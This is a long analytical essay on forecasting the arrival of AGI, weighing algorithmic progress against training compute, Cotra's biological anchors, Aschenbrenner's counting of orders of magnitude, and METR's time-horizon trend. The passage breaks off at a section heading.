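Kaplan wrote in a December 2026 post that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years, and that outside estimates of the compute used to train Claude have typically been too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, relays a stronger claim from the same post, that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run.

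GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from there, a 2026 run would have used 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶, which is less than five times GPT-4's compute, or growth of less than 1.7-fold a year. Since those models are far more capable than GPT-4, something other than the size of the training run must explain most of the difference.

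Like GPT-4o and o1, other models in Kaplan's figures have scores that differ for reasons other than loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had the same loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

Two caveats apply to the Anthropic figures. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOPs. Anthropic may also be unusually efficient. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their data.

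Even so, a forecast that extrapolates only physical compute probably leaves out the larger factor, algorithmic progress. In the Rosetta Stone estimates, the leading models gained 0.55 points of capability a year, about 0.3 of which came from better methods. The older estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year would still make compute the larger factor, but it left out the training methods behind o3. This is a problem for the argument from scaling, which owes much of its appeal to the steady growth of compute. Researchers know that growth to within a modest margin, but their estimates of algorithmic progress span more than an order of magnitude.

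### Gains that depend on scale

Both estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by removing improvements from small models one at a time and measuring how much more compute each model then needed. The 2024 estimate implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the improvements they tested accounted for a gain of less than tenfold, and the total stayed under a hundredfold even with generous allowances for those they could not test.

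Much of the missing gain seems to come from one change of design. Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly recurrent networks called LSTMs, which process text one token at a time. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current models, replaced them. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes and found that the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. If the two reducible losses fall as *C*^(−*x*) for the old design and *C*^(−*y*) for the new one, with *y* greater than *x*, the compute that the new design saves is

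saving ∝ *C*^(*y*/*x* − 1)

and it keeps rising with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times the transformer's compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times to reach a lower one. Extended to the typical training run of 2023, the curves imply a saving of 352 times. The switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice to the Chinchilla ratio adds another factor of 3.7, also dependent on scale. With 2.6 for everything else, the total comes to about 3,400, within a factor of seven of the 2024 estimate.

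This reconstruction extrapolates a long way from models with at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the total a great deal. But the 2024 data don't rule it out, since Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the exponents changed, and some fitted almost as well as the one they chose.

A gain of this kind complicates forecasting because it can grow without anyone inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of current transformers over LSTMs rises by 63 per cent a year because developers use about four times as much compute each year. Measured against ordinary transformers, the same models show no yearly improvement. If compute grew only 1.6-fold a year, their curve implies that the advantage over LSTMs would rise by about 18 per cent a year. Part of what looks like independent algorithmic progress would therefore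 slow down along with compute growth.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks it has little effect on the figures that AI companies use internally, because a company probably compares each year's methods with the previous year's, not with those of 2012. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should test the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget, where the gain might be 2.5-fold. The correction is small because the budget only tripled between measurements. Companies could show how much scale affects their figures by publishing both numbers.

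### Gains that don't multiply

Developers adopt many improvements together, and the combined gain can be smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from the changes in their experiments and got a predicted improvement of 21.7-fold over the LSTM, but the combined model achieved 7.9-fold. Presumably some of the changes fix the same problem, so making both adds less than their separate gains imply. A research team that reports ten improvements of 20 per cent each has therefore not necessarily made training six times as efficient.

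Very different kinds of changes seem to combine better. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each year, and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, and multiplying them gives a 44-fold reduction, or about 1.9-fold a year. This is well below the Rosetta Stone figure, which may be because many gains appear only at larger scale, but the experiment also left out anything that companies keep secret.

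### What counts as an algorithm

Patel and Han's result raises the question of whether "algorithmic progress" is a good name for what researchers measure. Better data counts as an algorithmic gain because it lowers the compute needed for a given score, but future gains from data may differ from future gains from better mathematics. In 2019, a typical open dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, developers were scraping the whole web and training classifiers to choose the most useful pages. There is a limit to how far they can filter a fixed stock of text. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection helps small models most, because large ones have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

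Distillation causes a different problem. A developer trains a large model, then uses its outputs to teach a smaller one, which is much better than its own training compute would suggest. An analyst who counts only the small model's training compute will mistake the large model's compute for algorithmic progress. The Rosetta Stone estimate excludes models known to be distilled, but developers rarely disclose everything that went into their training data. Any count of the operations in a single run, including Anthropic's, can also leave out the compute that produced synthetic data.

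Reasoning models make it even harder to separate algorithmic progress from added compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to these models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but part of that gain comes from extra inference compute rather than a more efficient method.

Measures of algorithmic progress miss some real improvements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of engineers who work hard to keep ever larger groups of chips busy. If they succeed, the share of the chips' capacity in use stays the same, so an outsider records a large increase in compute and no algorithmic progress. Patel and Han make a similar point about model design, which has often been valuable because it made very large runs possible.

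### Compute for experiments

Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips. A rough calculation suggests that a final training run can be a small part of a company's computing. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million hours on an H100 working at 40 per cent of its top speed, which costs about $200 million at $3 an hour. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of this goes to serving customers, but the company can still run a great many experiments for each model it releases. This fits Kaplan's remark that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though the size of the final run is less informative than it used to be.

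Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this dependence:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Quadrupling research compute with the same labour makes progress about 1.9 times as fast, though this figure depends on the exponents chosen for the model. AI systems that do research would add to the labour. But research budgets have grown enormously since 2012, and progress in algorithmic efficiency has not sped up in proportion, which suggests that each improvement takes more work to find than the one before. A developer may need a growing supply of experimental compute to keep improving at the same rate.

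Progress can also come in bursts. Cotra and Denain measured a steeper fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026, which may reflect such a burst. In *gw's Shortform* (gw 2026), the forum user gw offers the ordinary explanation that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. If that is right, the steeper fall reflects both a research backlog and a jump in physical compute, and extrapolating it would treat both as a permanent rate of progress.

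Because progress in methods depends on experiments, the last column of the table of growth rates is too optimistic for the years after a slowdown. The figures there are based on methods improving at the old rate while physical compute grows only 1.6-fold a year. If the yearly gain from methods also fell, from threefold to 1.5-fold, a 20,000-fold increase in effective compute would take 11 years instead of six.

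## Turning effective compute into a date for AGI

To get a date for AGI from the growth rate of effective compute, a forecaster also needs to know how much effective compute AGI requires. Premise 3 is a claim about that amount, which nobody can measure in advance. Some forecasters estimate it by comparing machines with brains. Others measure how much effective compute rose between two past models and argue that another rise of the same size will be enough to reach AGI.

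### Six biological anchors

Cotra (2020) made the most detailed comparison with brains in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI, or transformative AI, is a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. Although this defines TAI by its impact rather than its ability, later writers have mostly treated Cotra's date as a date for AGI.

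Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but how much compute went into "training" it depends on what counts as training. The smallest estimate comes from counting only one person growing up. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, for a total of 10²⁴ operations. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because machines need far more data than people do (reading GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes). She then raised the figure again to 10²⁸, because some company would probably have built transformative AI already if so little compute were enough.

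The largest estimate counts the operations performed by every animal brain since the first neurons. Most of those animals were tiny, so Cotra took the nematode worm as typical. With about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ operations a second, the total over 10¹⁶ seconds is about 10⁴¹ operations.

Three of the anchors in between assume a neural network that does ten times as much computation as a brain, 10¹⁶ operations for each second of human-speed work, and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. For these,

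training compute = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

A scaling law gives the number of data points, roughly 10¹⁴. Cotra calls the seconds per data point the effective horizon length. It is how much experience is needed to tell whether a small change to the model helps or harms it. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months for learning to run a long project. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three ranges.

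| Anchor | Basis | Median compute, 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person growing up, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Network, about 32 seconds per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Network with one parameter per byte of human DNA, years per data point | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Network, about 9 hours per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
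| Long horizon | Network, about a year per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

### From the anchors to 2050

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each amount. According to Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. Better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years. The resulting chance of transformative AI was about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

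A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how these assumptions produce a date. Cotra forecast that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, enough for 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, very close to the forecast. If methods double in efficiency every two and a half years, effective compute grows by 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32, or about 2.5-fold, a year. By 2025 better methods would have cut the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to 7.5 × 10³³ FLOP, 7.3 orders of magnitude more than the forecast run. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would close that gap in about 19 years, around 2044.

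### What went wrong with the inputs

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, mostly because of further thought and discussion rather than new events. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. Both dates soon looked late. By March 2026 Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that forecasts she had made that January about AI's programming ability were already much too conservative.

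In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, traced the error to an underestimate of how fast methods improve. He relied on a check by John Crox, who replaced the assumptions in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had been roughly right about spending and chip prices, but they had expected methods to improve by about 30 per cent a year, whereas Epoch AI's figure was 200 per cent, or threefold. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, effective compute was growing 10.7-fold. With these numbers, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030.

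Cotra based her estimate of how fast methods improve mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not aim at it directly as they could at an image benchmark. She also warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

The next table repeats the simplified calculation with different growth rates. In the last column, physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year until 2030 and 1.6-fold a year afterwards, to allow for limits on chips and money.

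| Anchor | Cotra's rates | Methods improve threefold a year | Methods threefold, physical compute also faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2028 | 2027 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 2037 | 2036 |

Changing only the rate for methods brings the medium-horizon date forward by 12 years and the long-horizon date by 21. Even the image study's rate, without Cotra's adjustment, would have given 2039 for the medium horizon. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The dates for the short and long horizons are 23 years apart at Cotra's rates but nine years apart in the last column.

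The later dates in the faster columns depend on methods improving threefold a year for well over a decade, which is uncertain. For the short-horizon anchor, Cotra allowed for only a hundredfold gain in total by 2100, which methods improving at that rate would pass in just over four years.

According to Alexander, the blogger nostalgebraist objected early on that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, such as the one for algorithmic progress. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed several inputs and concluded that 2025–2040 was the most likely period for transformative AI. He also complained that Cotra had used single numbers for how fast computing prices fall and algorithms improve, without allowing for error. This, he argued, made the forecast overconfident, and a range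 of rates would have put the chance of transformative AI before 2030 above 8 per cent.

### Whether brains constrain the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted the date of AGI by asking when computers would draw that much power. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute, gives Yudkowsky's main historical example. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010 from the growth of computing power. Hardware reached his projected level in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

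This example is weaker against Cotra than it seems, because Moravec estimated when a machine could run a program as demanding as a brain, while Cotra counted the vastly larger amount of compute needed to train one. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a new approach to AI before the current one could produce AGI in the 2050s. As Alexander notes, no such approach has appeared, but Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI sooner than Cotra did.

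Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was still useful for setting limits. If evolution's 10⁴¹ operations would be enough, and developers could afford the equivalent within the century, AGI this century is likely whichever anchor is right. Cotra gave one reason to think that evolution's total is more than enough. AlphaStar, a 2019 program that played the strategy game StarCraft, used less compute in training than all animal brains used in one second of evolution. If AI needed as much compute as evolution to reach the same abilities, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first tiny animals with neurons.

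The total may be too low to serve as an upper limit, because it covers only brains. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' surroundings, which could take much more compute. Even a firm upper limit of 10⁴¹ would not help anyone choose between 2030 and 2045 as the date for AGI.

Recent models provide a rough test of the lower anchors. If methods improved threefold a year from 2020, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, and no model trained with that much effective compute has had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's. The short-horizon anchor's median is about 80 times Grok 4's effective compute.

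Alexander takes the horizon to mean the length of task that AGI must handle, and rules out a horizon of seconds because models can already do tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in each training data point. Developers trained today's models mostly to predict the next token, which is a very short horizon, yet they can do these hours-long tasks. This suggests that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer tasks, which is evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

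### Counting orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated from the progress between GPT models and used no brain estimates. The first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever secondary-school pupil. Aschenbrenner counted the orders of magnitude of effective compute between the two models, then projected how many further orders of magnitude developers would add by the end of 2027.

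| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019–2023 (orders of magnitude) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027, forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Better methods | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |

The forecast extends two trends, each adding about half an order of magnitude a year to effective compute. Together they multiply it about tenfold a year, or by nearly five orders of magnitude between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner concluded that another jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could plausibly produce a system able to do the work of an AI researcher, which was his standard for AGI.

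He left a third source of growth out of the total because he couldn't put it on the same scale. He called it "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step, using tools and working with longer inputs. He expected it to turn chatbots into agents that could work alone for weeks.

The forecast for effective compute has held up well so far. Grok 4, released 28 months after GPT-4, used 25 times as much physical compute, a gain of 1.4 orders of magnitude. If methods improved three- to sixfold a year, they would add another 1.1 to 1.8, for a total of 2.5 to 3.2, compared with 2.3 on Aschenbrenner's trend. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so physical compute contributed at most 0.7 orders of magnitude over GPT-4. Three and a half years of better methods would bring their total to between 2.4 and 3.4, compared with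 3.5 on the trend. Aschenbrenner expected physical compute and methods to contribute about equally, but *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of recent progress to methods.

Unhobbling also went largely as predicted. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner suggested that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to correct their own errors and reason at much greater length. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months later. He also expected models to learn how a company works, as a new employee does, but they have made less progress on this. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. With a year left in the forecast, the inputs are roughly where he predicted, but AI has not taken over the work of an AI researcher.

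### Whether equal steps are equally useful

The main weakness of the count is its assumption that a second step of five orders of magnitude would bring as much progress as the first. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, ten times the compute removes about 34 per cent of the reducible loss, so five orders of magnitude remove about 87 per cent. The next five remove 87 per cent of what is left, so the second step lowers the loss by only about an eighth as much as the first.

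Usefulness could still grow by more in the second step. Suppose any mistake ruins a job, and an agent's chance of making one at each stage falls in the same proportion as the reducible loss, from 8 per cent to 1 per cent and then to 0.125 per cent. The longest job the agent has a 50 per cent chance of finishing grows from 8 stages to 69 in the first step, and from 69 to 554 in the second. Both steps span the same number of orders of magnitude, and we can't tell from that number whether the extra 485 stages are enough to replace a researcher.

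Aschenbrenner's forecast can also be placed on Cotra's compute scale. Allowing for two or three years of better methods, GPT-4's training run was equivalent to between 2 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods. Adding the five orders of magnitude in the forecast gives about 3 × 10³¹, slightly above the short-horizon anchor. Expecting AGI in 2027 on this basis therefore assumes that short-horizon training is enough, a possibility Cotra weighted at 20 per cent. If the medium-horizon anchor is right, AGI needs about a thousand times more effective compute. That would take three more years if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, but about eight if hardware growth slowed to 1.6-fold a year and progress in methods to 1.5-fold.

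## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasts based on effective compute depend on a guess about how much of it AGI requires. A more direct method instead extends a trend in what AI systems can do. Forecasters most often use the trend from METR, which estimates the length of the software tasks an AI agent can complete and plots it against the model's release date. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project considered this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

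### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another, with only a few examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Making a financial program run 30 times faster by writing special code for graphics chips takes eight hours. A program scores every task.

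METR timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempted the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average, and their roughly 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. Researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no usable time. AI agents then tried each task about eight times.

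Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from certain success to certain failure:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and the researchers choose *h* and β to match the agent's results. When *t* equals *h* the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour and a slope of about 1. The curve therefore gives it an 80 per cent chance on a 15-minute task, 20 per cent on a four-hour task and 6 per cent on a 16-hour task.

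A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish these tasks much faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that a task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

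The times also come from people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same problems in METR's own software. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take a maintainer about two to eight hours.

### The trend since 2019

GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of about 110 minutes in 2025. The horizons of the models between them lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95 per cent interval 166 to 240), or about every seven months.

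In January 2026 METR replaced some of the tasks and added others, bringing the total to 228. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A forecaster could therefore justify any of these doubling times from the same chart by choosing a different start date.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95 per cent interval |
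|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | – |

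The forum post *METR Time Horizons* described the change as an increase in annual growth from roughly threefold to roughly tenfold. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once developers could no longer scale up reinforcement learning cheaply.

That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but by then METR's old tasks could no longer have revealed one. In May, METR had warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the best models could do nearly every task in the collection. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human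 Work* (2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed 40, but soon judged this too conservative. The older trend would have given a little under 20 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so the result was at the top of Cotra's range a month before the end of the year.

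### From a working week to a working year

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. A 40-hour horizon has to double about 2.1 times to reach a month (log₂(167 ÷ 40)) and about 5.6 times to reach a year.

| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months (mid-2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
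| Working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months (summer 2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and projected that the time horizon would reach one month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even at the old doubling time, a projection from the current horizon gives an earlier date, because the horizon has grown so much since then.

If the true horizon today were 4 hours instead of 40, every date projected at the fast rate would be a year later. Using the old rate, by contrast, delays the date for tasks that take a working year by 20 months, and the dates for longer tasks by more.

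### How far the numbers can be trusted

Critics have found many faults in the individual horizons. They have done less damage to the trend, at least over the long run.

The worst problem has been the shortage of long tasks. With METR's original collection, the 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a note for METR of having "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The January collection raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the interval for that model. But even this was soon too few for Opus 4.6, and a handful of tasks could change its result a great deal. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks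 on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of them.

METR replies that the errors affect all the models in the same direction. If the tasks around one hour are unusually easy, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the slope of the line hardly changes. The horizon also doubled nearly 12 times from GPT-2 to o3, so a twofold mistake about o3 would change the estimated doubling time by about 9 per cent. This defence is much weaker for recent progress. The increase from Opus 4.5's horizon to a working week is slightly less than three doublings, so a twofold mistake at either end would change the rate by about a third. The seven-month doubling time is therefore much more reliable than the 3.6-month one, which matters more for forecasts.

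Human completion times are another source of error. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January collection, and relied on estimates for the rest. By METR's analysis, 80 per cent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and 80 per cent of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three. Even if these errors are random, the longest estimates tend to be too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they look. METR thinks correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60 per cent cut.

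METR's times also err in the other direction, because they leave out people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in November to see how much these errors matter. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

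These changes affect the forecast only modestly. At the fast rate, the horizon would reach a working month in about 12 months if it is 17 hours today, or about 3 months if it is 92 hours, instead of 7 months. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR's figures suggest, and horizons would be growing faster than measured.

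The choice of tasks has affected the estimated doubling time more than the human completion times have. When METR changed its collection of tasks in January, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the period and most of the tasks were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The November figure comes from yet another collection, so the small difference between it and the earlier figure of four months may not reflect any change in AI.

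### Whether the curve creates the trend

*How to game the METR plot* makes the more basic objection that, once METR assumes a logistic curve, each new model that solves one more task will almost automatically land on the line, especially since METR mostly tests models it expects to be the best so far. A commenter on the post replied that the logistic curve only finds the middle of the range where an agent goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing, and that many other methods would find the same point. On this view, any suspicion should fall on the logarithmic scale.

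The commenter is right about the curve, and a logarithmic scale does not by itself produce a straight line either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the horizon calculation does not use the model's release date. The line would therefore have gone flat if AI had stopped improving in 2024.

The logistic curve does distort particular horizons. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and fitting these failures makes the curve shallower, which stretches it at the long end. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

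Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each length of task was from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, rather than assuming, as METR did, that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between two minutes and half an hour, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. When they plotted a score for general ability on all the tasks instead of the horizon, they got almost the same line as METR's. The steady trend in ability therefore seems to be real, even where human time is a poor unit for it. But difficulty may not keep rising at the same pace above 30 hours, the length of the longest task in their data. If it levels off there, horizons could easily jump suddenly, and if it rises steeply, progress would appear to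 plateau.

### Reliability and other kinds of work

Employers would rarely accept a worker who fails half the time, but METR measures horizons at 50% success because that level is the easiest to estimate. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate (204 days against 207). There are too few tasks to measure horizons at higher levels. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

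A simple model gives a rough idea of the higher levels. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of fatally going wrong in each minute of human working time. The chance of success then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work:

chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

This fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve. For a 40-hour horizon, it gives the lengths below. The last two columns show how long it would take for the horizon at each level to also reach 40 hours.

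| Success rate | Longest task | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | – | – |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 6 hours | 10 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 22 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 34 months | 66 months |

Whether someone needs 50 or 99 per cent therefore makes a difference of about two years at the fast rate.

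The table may overstate recent models' abilities. By METR's logistic curve, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, less than the four hours (a third of 12) that the forecasting model assumes. The reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* put 80% horizons even lower, arguing that a few unexpectedly hard tasks of a given length pull the success rate down. A statistician who works with METR replied with a similar analysis that gave 80% horizons about twice METR's, and suggested that the low figures came from treating researchers' rough estimates of task length as measured times. The disagreement shows that estimates at high reliability are very uncertain, but the reanalysis calculated that the lower horizons would delay its forecasts by only one to two years.

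Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found horizons for mathematics similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models misread what is on the screen. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons in visual work grew as fast as those in software, they would trail by 19 to 24 months at the fast rate and by three to four years at the old one. METR found exponential growth in several other fields, but the speed-up since 2024 may cover fewer fields. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in other measures may be limited to tasks that a program can check. Models fell short of people on the judgement tasks in METR's update. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds far shorter horizons in OpenAI's and Google's internal data.

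On some well-specified projects, the measured horizon seems instead to understate what agents can do. Cotra notes that by February 2026 agents had written a web browser and a compiler, which were imperfect but would have taken a person weeks or months. The best measured horizon at the time was about 12 hours.

### Whether growth must become faster than exponential

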